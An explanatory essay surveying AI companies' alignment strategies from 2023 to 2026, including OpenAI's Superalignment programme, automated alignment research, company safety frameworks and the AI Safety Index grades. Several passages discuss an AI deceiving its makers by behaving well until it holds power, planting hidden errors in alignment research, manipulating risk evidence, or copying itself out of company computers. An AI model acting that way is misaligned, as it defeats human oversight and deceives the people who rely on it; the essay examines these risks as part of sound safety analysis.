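These calculations treat the probabilities as known. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published three months before Karnofsky's post, describes how the company meant to work without knowing them. It distinguishes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic ones, existing techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are already largely enough for alignment. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, alignment is essentially unsolvable, rather than just very hard, so nobody should build very advanced AI.

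Anthropic's response, which it calls a portfolio, is to seek better techniques for making AI safe and better tests of how safe an AI is. If alignment is easy, developers can use the techniques and confirm that they worked. If its difficulty is intermediate, which is where the company expects to make the most difference, the techniques may prevent a catastrophe. If alignment is impossible, the techniques will fail, but the tests may let Anthropic convince others that it is impossible. The company gives no probabilities for these three scenarios, and says that one of its top priorities is to find out which kind it is in.

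Anthropic also explains why it doesn't commit to a detailed plan. Its staff think ways of detecting and fixing safety problems may be extremely hard to plan in advance, so they tend to believe that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless". They may have next steps in mind, but treat them as short-term bets that they will change as they learn more. Anthropic and its rivals have since published more detailed documents.

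Anthropic's portfolio differs from Karnofsky's playbook. Karnofsky wants each play to help in the world as it is, while some of Anthropic's work helps only if alignment has a particular level of difficulty. That is a reasonable way to deal with uncertainty about how difficult alignment is. But if alignment is impossible, survival requires something much like a plan, in which each step depends on the one before. Anthropic would have to recognise the situation and convince the world's institutions, which would then have to stop the development of dangerous AI. Anthropic warns that the signs may be sudden and hard to spot, and that such a scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

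### Four routes to survival

Humanity may have several ways to survive AI and need only one of them. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. In the alignment story, extremely powerful AIs exist but their goals don't lead them to destroy people, perhaps because they are indifferent to us. In the oversight story, some of these AIs do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

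The philosophers compare the four layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice does no harm if another slice covers it. They count humanity as destroyed if, over a few thousand years, it goes extinct, its numbers fall drastically and lastingly, or people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. They calculate the probability of this by multiplying together each layer's chance of failing, given that all the layers before it have failed.

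They apply the method to five imaginary forecasters. In the table below, each percentage under a route is the chance that the route succeeds if those to its left have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
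| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

A sixth forecaster, who gives each route a 5% to 25% chance of success, supposedly gets a risk between 24% and 81%. The lower figure looks like a mistake, since four routes that each have a 75% chance of failure give a risk of about 32%.

The moderate optimist's row reverses the all-or-nothing example, in which survival needs four things to happen, each with a 50% chance, and humanity survives about 6% of the time. Here any one of the four is enough, so humanity perishes about 6% of the time. Cappelen and colleagues argue that even fairly conservative estimates give a risk of at least 5%, and that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in the survival stories to rule out a significant risk.

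The moderate optimist's 50% for oversight also looks generous. That estimate applies to a world where the first three routes have failed, so powerful AIs exist and some of them aim to get rid of people. The philosophers themselves say that strategic conflict between AIs and humanity makes oversight harder. They also argue that oversight has to be almost perfect, because small risks add up over thousands of years.

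### When one measure undercuts another

Having four routes is a reason for separate efforts only if work on one doesn't block another. Cappelen and colleagues describe a case where safety work blocks a ban. In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned the research in time. Cappelen and colleagues think more people should prepare to use an accident, or a near miss, to argue for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since accidents do harm and any particular one may do little to bring about a ban.

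One commenter under Karnofsky's post made a similar complaint. The commenter argued that a careful AI company needs investors and staff, and will struggle to attract them if it says too loudly that everyone should slow down. The commenter therefore expected such a company to oppose any regulation that would substantially slow its progress, which would weaken the second play while the company carried out the third. The commenter also guessed that Anthropic's existence had already brought powerful AI three to five months closer by pushing OpenAI to release products sooner.

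Karnofsky replied that companies in other industries have supported regulation that slowed them down. He also thought it was a big leap to conclude that releasing a product earlier would make AI that transforms the world arrive earlier. That seems a fair criticism of the estimate, but the conflict between the two plays doesn't depend on it. In the invented example, a fourth measure that cancelled the effect of the third would leave the risk at 25%, the same as without the fourth.

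Another commenter raised a danger that the playbook didn't cover. Aligned AIs of about human ability might speed up the creation of more capable AI much more than they speed up the thinking needed to handle it, such as alignment research for the next generation or working out how people and AIs can coordinate. Humanity would then gain opportunities for serious mistakes faster than the wisdom to avoid them. The commenter suggested research on making AIs better at philosophy. Karnofsky agreed that this was a major concern. He said he had focused on misalignment because the forum's readers did, and that adapted versions of his four plays could help here too.

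Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has since accepted this worry about governance but not about alignment research. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that alignment research looks very similar to research on making AI more capable, so AIs that greatly speed up one should be able to speed up the other, if companies will pay for the computing power. He was less hopeful about governance, which takes different skills, and the people who work on it may not want to use AI to speed it up. He said that working out how to speed up governance would be one of his top two choices if he had to change careers.

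### Disasters as warnings

In the same discussion, a commenter defended the playbook by distinguishing disaster, in which something very bad happens, from doom, an extinction-level catastrophe with no recovery. Unless takeoff is extremely fast, the commenter argued, people should see AI disasters before doom and treat them as warnings. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for example, arguably led to arms control that has so far helped prevent an all-out nuclear war.

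The commenter gave two further reasons for hope. One was that killing everyone is far harder than killing half of humanity. As a rule of thumb, the effort needed to kill all but a fraction *p* of people should grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, which would make killing 99% at least fifty times as hard as killing 50%. The other was that companies have commercial reasons to avoid harm. Uber's self-driving division never really recovered after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and the company sold it in 2020. Karnofsky accepted that companies would have commercial reasons to reduce some of the risk, but worried that these reasons would run out while more risk reduction was still needed.

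If warnings come reliably and people act on them, the first critical try is less frightening, because people will have learned from smaller failures. But doom may also arrive without a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the two possibilities. If C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe and E a permanent existential outcome, then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The catastrophe C can serve as a warning only in the first term. The second term includes cases where C never occurs, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power.

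An AI like the one in Yudkowsky's example, which behaves well to deceive its makers, would also give people no warning. Karnofsky said in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, that such an AI could succeed by doing nothing hostile while people put it in charge of more and more. He said this would leave people who worry about alignment in an almost impossible position.

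Even a visible accident may not lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues think a small accident is likely but unlikely to bring about a ban, while a large one would be more persuasive but is less likely. People must also be able to see that an AI caused the accident and that adjusting the system wouldn't easily have prevented it. Otherwise they will blame human error or fix the one feature that went wrong. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and nobody has banned them. The defence from warnings therefore has some merit, but it depends on a slow enough takeoff, an AI that shows its faults early, and people who respond with more than a patch.

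### The default odds since 2023

Karnofsky's case depends on what he expects to happen by default, which he did not quantify in 2023. In the 2025 interview, he rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10, yet guessed that "we'll probably get a happy ending even if we do a horrible job". The programme's written summary gives this as odds of roughly 50/50. By then he worked at Anthropic, so his job gave him an interest in the answer, as did his wife's stake.

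Karnofsky's hopeful story has two stages. In the first, AIs of roughly human ability may have goals that people don't share, but they don't aim to take over or aren't able to, and relatively simple precautions might get useful work out of them. In the second, a few months of that work could amount to millions of person-years of research on alignment, measuring risk and enforcing agreements, in time for superintelligence. The second stage depends on the first, as steps in a plan do, but Karnofsky is comfortable without a plan because he expects the first stage to go tolerably well even if people handle it badly.

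Wiblin, again the interviewer, objected that the most reckless company might decide the outcome however careful the others were. Karnofsky replied that, historically, the side with most of the resources usually wins, and that police generally keep order even though criminals accept fewer constraints. If the leading companies' AIs were mostly well behaved, he would expect them to detect and stop the bad ones. But he conceded that "we do have a problem" if the less responsible companies aren't behind. Success therefore depends on those companies being behind, which none of the four plays guarantees.

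He then considered the idea that partial victories are worth nothing, which he called the "logistic success curve". Yudkowsky had used the phrase in the title of a 2017 MIRI dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. The S-shaped curve plots the chance of success against effort. On a standard logistic curve, one unit of effort near the middle can raise the chance from 38% to 62%, while the same unit far to the left raises it from 0.7% to 1.8%. So two people can agree about how much a measure improves the odds and still disagree about whether it is worth much, because they disagree about the current chance of success.

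Early progress still helps on this curve. Going from 0.7% to 1.8% more than doubles the chance of survival and brings the steep part nearer. Partial work achieves nothing only if the curve is a cliff. Karnofsky said he had tried hard to understand why anyone would believe that and had failed. His best guess was that such people expect any powerful AI to pursue some goal ruthlessly, so its goals must match people's exactly or it will kill everyone. He thinks this overlooks AIs that resemble people, with mixed and sometimes ugly motives but no determination to rule the world.

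In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025 and published in June 2026, Shah also said he had seen no particularly compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, though several arguments made it plausible enough to justify a lot of work. For example, companies might accidentally train AIs to deceive. But he expected that training to reward results over a week or a month at most. An AI trained this way would most naturally learn to cheat for a good score within that time, but a motive for taking over the world seems to require much longer-term goals. Like Christiano, he expected people to see many of the problems in advance, though he accepted that an AI might wait until it was strong enough to win.

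Shah didn't infer much from the good behaviour of the models of the time, because the problems that worried him, such as overseeing an AI whose reasoning people can't follow, hadn't yet arrived. His argument about training gets weaker as companies train AI on longer tasks, which Karnofsky, who makes a similar argument, expects them to do. Shah didn't give a probability for his view in this discussion, but according to the summary *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, he had once put the chance that AI would be safe without additional intervention at 90%. According to Wiblin, most people working on AI safety are more pessimistic and think AIs will probably end up with catastrophically wrong goals unless people make a massive effort.

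Nobody has a standard method for settling this. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes, each estimate reflects one person's judgement of how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard alignment is, how well governments will cope and what might go wrong. Karnofsky's 50/50 and Shah's old 90% also apply to different scenarios, since Karnofsky was imagining a reckless world and Shah a world without extra safety work.

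Max Harms argues that the odds are much worse in *why teaching AI right from wrong could get everyone killed*, a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He holds that repeated self-improvement will distort any broad preferences an AI has about the world, even ones that people share, and that such preferences will lead the AI to attempt a violent takeover once it is powerful enough. He thinks the only safe design is an AI that has no such preferences, defers entirely to its operators, and doesn't mind if they modify it or shut it down. According to the programme, no AI company is working on this strategy. If Harms is right, companies that give their models slightly better values are improving a design that will fail anyway, and a safe outcome requires all of them to change course.

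## 2023 to 2026: the AI companies' own plans and the grades they received

In March 2023 Yudkowsky made the no-plan charge to a general audience in *TIME* magazine. He wrote that he expected everyone to die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under the conditions at the time, and that nobody had proposed a plan for building one and surviving. He said that OpenAI openly intended to "make some future AI do our AI alignment homework", and that just hearing this should make any sensible person panic. He also said that DeepMind, the other leading laboratory, had "no plan at all".

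He accused DeepMind of having no plan and OpenAI of having a terrible one. The second accusation has mattered more, because OpenAI turned the idea into a formal programme four months later, and people at Anthropic have since built on it too.

### Having AI do the alignment research

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI admitted that it had no solution for aligning AI systems much smarter than people, because current methods rely on people judging what the AI does and people won't be able to reliably supervise such systems. It proposed using AI systems to do the research needed to align more capable ones, an approach called automated alignment research.

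Developers first train an AI that is roughly as good as a human researcher and collect enough evidence that it isn't working against them. They give it alignment problems, and people check the results with help from other AI systems and throw out whatever is wrong. The developers use the remaining results to align a somewhat more capable system, which becomes the new researcher, and the process repeats. Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team with the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, described this as bootstrapping in an interview, Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He expected the first automated researcher to work on aligning its own successor, and some later system to work out how to align superintelligence, using methods that nobody can describe yet.

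The loop can work only as well as its first system, so most of OpenAI's programme focused on that system. The team would use AI to help people grade work that is too hard for them to grade alone, and study how training on tasks people can grade carries over to tasks they can't. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. It would then check its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the methods caught them.

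Leike expected AI to take over the work task by task rather than researcher by researcher. He wanted it to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks because the share left to people limits how much they can get done. If AI does a share *f* of the work in negligible time, the same people can get through 1/(1 − *f*) times as much, which is 100 times as much at 99% and 1,000 times at 99.9%. But people still have to check the results. If checking a result properly takes a tenth of the time that producing it would have taken, they can go at most ten times as fast as before, however many chips the company buys. To go faster, they have to let AI do most of the checking too, and trust it to check correctly.

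An AI that can do alignment research can probably also help make AI more capable. Leike accepted this, but thought alignment would gain more because fewer people work on it. If automation added the equivalent of 1,000 researchers each to an alignment field of 100 and a capabilities field of 10,000, alignment work would grow elevenfold and capabilities work by a tenth. But this would require companies to give the two kinds of work similar amounts of computing power. If they divided AI labour in the same proportions as their human staff, alignment's share of the work would stay the same.

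### The circularity objection

In the interview, Filan raised the main objection with Leike. An automated alignment researcher has to be clever and creative, make plans, and understand misalignment very well, and this combination sounds dangerous in itself. He asked whether developers who could align such a system would have any problems left for it to solve. If they couldn't align it, it's hard to see why they should trust its research.

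Leike said the order in which AI systems acquire skills is an empirical question. Developers can measure how good a model is at lying consistently, or at copying itself out of the company's computers, and compare this with how useful the model is for research. He hoped for a period in which models are very useful but not yet very good at the frightening skills.

He also denied that the researcher would need long-term goals. People could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiments after a paper, and fit the pieces together themselves. Filan thought this was in tension with automating 99.9% of the work, because anyone deciding what to do next needs the big picture. Leike answered that developers can describe the big picture in the AI's instructions without training it to bring about a result four years away. People would reward each suggestion when it arrived. An AI trained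 this way would be less capable than one trained on final results, but he accepted that, since a tool for OpenAI's own researchers doesn't have to compete in a market. This is a good answer for an AI built specially for this purpose. It works less well if the company uses its ordinary models, which do have to compete and which it has good reason to train on long tasks.

Another reply is that checking research is easier than producing it. OpenAI's alignment researchers argued this in 2022, before the Superalignment team existed. Plenty of students can follow a proof they could never have found, and a company can run an experiment that an AI proposes and see what happens. If checking is easy enough, people can rely on the results that pass without having to trust the AI that produced them, which removes the circularity.

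The objection rests on the assumption that usefulness and danger arrive together and that a partly trustworthy system isn't much use, while this reply rests on the assumption that the people checking the work can tell when it is bad. The reply's assumption is most plausible for code, experiments with a clear measurement, and formal proofs, which a computer can verify. But a proof establishes only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and somebody still has to judge whether those assumptions describe a real AI.

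The reply looks weak for other parts of alignment. Leike himself called the problem "still so vague and confusing" and said experts disagreed a lot about which directions were promising. If experts can't agree about each other's work, they will struggle to judge an AI's. Reviewers are also used to honest mistakes, which turn up more or less anywhere, while a misaligned AI could deliberately place errors where nobody was likely to look.

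Anthropic raises more or less Filan's objection in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It warns that by the time AI can do most AI research, AI systems might be producing much of the analysis behind the company's own risk assessments, and might be very good at deception and at hiding evidence. It recommends that developers consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence, but doesn't explain how anyone would meet that standard.

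Repeating the loop adds its own risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each system has a 95% chance of aligning the next one properly. The chance of getting through ten rounds is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per round, it is about 90%. These figures assume that the odds never change and that nobody catches an old mistake. Leike expected the odds to improve, since every round brings more brainpower to the problem. But if an early system is successfully deceiving people, the extra brainpower works against them.

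### What happened to Superalignment

OpenAI gave its new team four years, until mid-2027, to solve the core technical problems, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. *AISN 14*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, called the team the largest commitment to alignment by any leading AI laboratory or government. Yudkowsky could still think the plan was bad, but OpenAI now had written steps, a deadline, a budget and two named people in charge. It had less of a plan for what would follow. Its announcement mentions that superintelligence would require new governance institutions, but leaves them to others.

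The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other work. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six people familiar with the team who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power.

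Nobody seems to have defined the promise. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or nearly all of it in the last year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI hadn't technically broken the promise by May 2024. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but the same source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

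OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment, but it said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with the rest of its research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman publicly thanked Leike and described a different approach, with more testing of the models under development and less theory about how to make future ones safe. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward".

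This replaces a plan with something closer to the argument for adjusting as evidence comes in. OpenAI has since gone further in that direction. The Future of Life Institute notes that the company now treats AGI as continuous progress rather than a single transformative moment, and that its current safety principles begin with embracing uncertainty. But OpenAI has not abandoned the old idea, and one of its safety projects is called Automating Alignment.

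None of this is evidence for or against automated alignment research, because OpenAI never tried it on the scale it had announced. But it does support Christiano's view that the harder problem is institutional. The people who wrote the plan didn't control the chips it required, and the people who did had other priorities, which the published promise didn't change.

### Proposals from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

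Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a checklist in 2024 of what he thought the company had to do for AI to go well. He divided it into three chapters based on how capable Anthropic's strongest models were, so it didn't depend on forecasting dates. The company was then in the first chapter, preparation. He called the second chapter "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", almost exactly the phrase Yudkowsky had used to ridicule OpenAI.

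The checklist is a plan in that each chapter depends on the one before. Within a chapter, it is more like Karnofsky's playbook. Bowman developed that side in a 2025 proposal, *Putting up Bumpers*, which relies on continuous testing and overlapping safety mechanisms. The proposal was his own best guess, and Anthropic hadn't adopted it as policy.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April 2025. By AGI they meant a system about as good as the top 1% of skilled adults. They sorted the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks, where harm comes from many people and systems interacting, with no single one to blame. They concentrated on misuse and misalignment. Against misalignment, they proposed that developers try to train a model that behaves well and also put security around it in case the training fails.

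Decisions about release would then rest on safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence. A developer might argue that a model can't do serious harm, or that the safeguards would catch any attempt. As models become more capable, developers can no longer make the first argument, and the safety case depends entirely on the safeguards.

After this, Yudkowsky's "no plan at all" was no longer literally true of DeepMind. In its index, though, the Future of Life Institute describes the paper as a research agenda by the safety team, and records that it found no explicit strategy for how Google DeepMind will keep AGI aligned or under control. That is a harsh verdict on a detailed technical report, but it rests on a real distinction between a research agenda and a company strategy, since researchers who describe the work they intend to do can't commit their executives to wait if it isn't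 finished.

### What the companies have committed themselves to

The safety frameworks do commit executives, at least on paper. Five of the nine companies in the institute's 2026 index have one. The table lists the versions the institute examined, except for Anthropic, which updated its policy in July.

| Company | Framework | What triggers stronger measures | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Four capability thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
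| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" capabilities | Leadership, which can override the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Critical capability levels | Unclear, according to the institute's reviewers |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | "High" and "Critical" capabilities | Company managers; reviewers found no board power over releases |
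| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Numerical thresholds for a few risks | Nobody defined, according to the reviewers |

All five frameworks have triggers, and at least two state clearly who decides. None is meant to describe an end point. The Future of Life Institute looked separately for strategies for controlling AGI and for how society would govern it afterwards, and found no explicit one from any of the nine companies. Z.ai told the institute that it has an internal strategy but no public one.

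The companies have also weakened their commitments to act when a model reaches a trigger. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause if its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle. Google DeepMind wrote in the first version of its framework that it "would put on hold further deployment or development" in such a case. In the next version, a pause became something that a response plan "may involve", and the latest versions contain no such commitment. Meta replaced an explicit "Stop" at its highest threshold with "Develop with Mitigations". OpenAI still commits to halt development of a model that reaches its highest level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

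Anthropic defends its change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while the rest carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence events. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, lists the commitments that remain unconditional, such as keeping existing protections for models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

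Other commitments depend on the competition. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, an AI that can do most AI research, and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay as needed to contain the risk, for as long as it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make a strong case that their own systems are safe, it will match that case or wait until it can. Neither commitment covers the situation Wiblin put to Karnofsky, in which a careless competitor is close behind and the most reckless company decides the outcome. The policy constrains Anthropic least in that situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases it hasn't listed, but it doesn't promise to.

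Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned all along that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the new version as containing "almost no meaningful commitments" about decisions to release models. He complained that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one.

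Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement about whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and a separate trust must also approve. Outside reviewers may publish their disagreements, which could embarrass the company, but Anthropic's policy doesn't let them block its decisions.

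The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three wanted other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. They didn't say what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would make those judgments.

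### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic publishes more detail than the other companies about what it intends to do next. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) is a public list of goals with dates. The company calls them goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will openly grade its own progress. It hopes a public deadline will get many departments to cooperate on work they would otherwise put off.

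This has worked for some goals. Anthropic wanted its own testers to become better at breaking its safeguards than the outsiders it rewards for doing so. It built an automated system and compared it with the outsiders on eight questions about biological weapons, using three generations of the filters that block such requests. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the people took weeks or months. Anthropic met this goal more than two months early.

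Anthropic's alignment goal was to uphold its Constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. In October 2026 it reported that it had kept the document current and tested every assessed model against it, but had challenged its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It had also checked samples of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It then retired the goal while it thinks about "which goals are most effective for alignment". For now, it plans at a minimum to publish the current Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version.

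That left five dated goals: one on security, one on investigating attacks, one on monitoring the company's own AI development, and two on policy. None is mainly about alignment. Yet Anthropic thinks its systems might plausibly automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027, which is when AIs would begin aligning other AIs in earnest. The company may be right that a bad goal is worse than none. But it's easier to score attempts to break a filter than progress in making an AI trustworthy, so relying on public scores will tend to push work towards filters.

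Anthropic's trigger for that stage is unusually precise, and either of two conditions would meet it. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress reaches twice its expected rate and twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, with automation a plausible cause of much of the increase. If computing power and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold increase in a year, doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold increase, because two years of progress would happen in one.

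It is less certain that anyone could tell in time whether a model had crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It has changed the definition three times since then. Anthropic also says that it can't, on its own, guarantee any level of safety for AI beyond the threshold.

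Anthropic's policy creates a Responsible Scaling Officer with defined duties, but the public roadmap doesn't name anyone as responsible for individual goals. Neither document describes an end point. Anthropic wants to keep catastrophic risk low "through a period of rapid advances" but doesn't say what it expects afterward. It is working on a proposal for governments to control the pace of AI development, due in January 2027, and has promised to publish either the proposal or its reasons for not doing so.

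### The grades

The best-known attempt to grade the companies' work is the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute published the first edition in late 2024, with seven experts assessing six companies. For the second, in July 2025, the panel graded seven companies in six areas, according to the institute's announcement, *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* (Hardin, 2025). One area was existential safety, meaning a company's readiness for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above a D in it, and one reviewer wrote that none had anything like a "coherent, actionable plan".

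In December 2025 the panel graded eight companies, and again none got higher than a D. The Future of Life Institute concluded that none had shown a credible plan for preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control. It said that leaders at several companies had begun to talk more openly about existential risk, but that this hadn't yet led to numerical safety plans or concrete ways of dealing with alignment failures.

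The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Existential safety was again the weakest area. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. The small rise in the top grades may not reflect real improvement, since the panel had gained a new member and the Future of Life Institute keeps each panelist's grades confidential.

The institute's staff collect evidence on each indicator from company documents, research papers, news reports and a survey of the companies. The seven reviewers then give each company a letter grade in each area they know about, judging it against fixed descriptions rather than against the other companies. They decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades for each area, then averages the six area grades to get the company's overall grade.

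The overall grade is a poor measure of a company's plans because existential safety makes up only a sixth of it. Anthropic scored 2.66 overall in 2026, a C+ on a scale where an A is worth 4. It would still have had a C+ if the reviewers had given it zero for existential safety, and would have had a B if they had given it an A in that category.

Even the grade for existential safety covers more than whether a company has a plan. It combines the company's strategy with its internal monitoring, its own safety research and its support for outside researchers. The Future of Life Institute says that the reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the top three companies, and that these scored higher than the others only because of their research record and support for outside researchers. Companies graded D+ and those graded F apparently differed little on strategy alone.

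The institute sets a high standard for a strategy. It wants technical plans that are "highly likely" to solve the core problems of alignment and control very soon, clear criteria for halting, and defences against attacks by states. It also wants protocols to stop insiders from using superintelligence to seize power, and an account of how people will share the benefits if AI replaces most workers. It looked for numerical limits on the risk of losing control and found none at any company. The whole field would probably fail by this standard. Christiano said in 2022 that he knew of no plan that would work with acceptably high probability. The institute could fairly answer that a company building superintelligence has a heavier obligation than Christiano, who wasn't building it. Still, an F can mean either that a company hasn't bothered to do something or that nobody knows how to do it.

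The evidence also has limits, most of which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. The Institute relies mainly on what companies make public, so it can't always distinguish a poor strategy from a secret one. Z.ai, for example, received no visible credit for its internal strategy. The Institute also has to trust what companies report because it can't verify it. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Anthropic's latest policy and before the company dropped its alignment goal.

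Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute awarding the grades has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The grading criteria also reflect this campaign. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company completed the institute's survey. Both indicators fall under information sharing, so they count towards the overall grades but not the grades for existential safety.

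This is a reason to be careful with the letter grades, but much less reason to doubt the evidence behind them. Anyone can compare successive versions of Google DeepMind's framework and see that the company removed its promise to pause. The reviewers' summaries need more care. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said in the Future of Life Institute's announcement that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That goes further than Anthropic's written policy, which still requires the company to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks, although the explanation can take competitors' conduct into account.

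Five companies answered the survey in 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. The institute's Max Tegmark told Axios that there had been little or no interest at first and that the survey was now affecting discussions inside the companies.

Mistral, which came last and didn't return the survey, told Axios that the index penalises its approach of publishing its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Publishing them lets customers run the models themselves and add whatever controls they need. Mistral said it is also dangerous for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everybody. The institute can hardly dismiss that danger, since it wants a strategy to prevent extreme concentrations of power. But Mistral was defending a way of distributing today's models. A customer's controls don't help if the model can get around them, and the company can't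 take the weights back once they are public.

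## 2025: plans for the case where AGI comes within a few years

The companies' frameworks set out what happens when a model crosses some threshold, but not when that will be. In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, asked what anybody would do if it happened within two or three years. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), he complained that there were no detailed public plans for this case. He thought Bowman's checklist and an earlier list by Karnofsky were insufficient for the stakes, and added that neither man had meant his list as a full plan. He called his own post low-effort and hoped it would provoke better ones.

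### Why a 10% chance might be enough

Hobbhahn's median forecast was that in 2027 AI would be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss of ability, and that a year later companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers. He argued that AI had improved faster than most people expected and that the companies expected roughly the same timeline, and he saw no fundamental obstacle left. He noted that some people who had left the companies, and so had less reason to exaggerate, still expected AGI soon.

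He asked readers whose median forecast was later than his to treat the scenario as at least plausible, for example more than 10% likely, and concluded that there should be a plan. He also wrote that models were becoming capable enough that "acting without a clear plan is irresponsible".

A fairly small probability can matter this much because some preparations have to start early. Hobbhahn thought that some of the security a company needs when AI takes over its research would take a few years to develop, and wouldn't feel urgent until then. A company that waits for the probability to rise from 10% to 90% may start too late. Short timelines are also hardest for people who would rather adjust as evidence comes in. If it takes six months to find a flaw, fix it and check the repair, two years allow only four rounds, compared with twenty in ten years.

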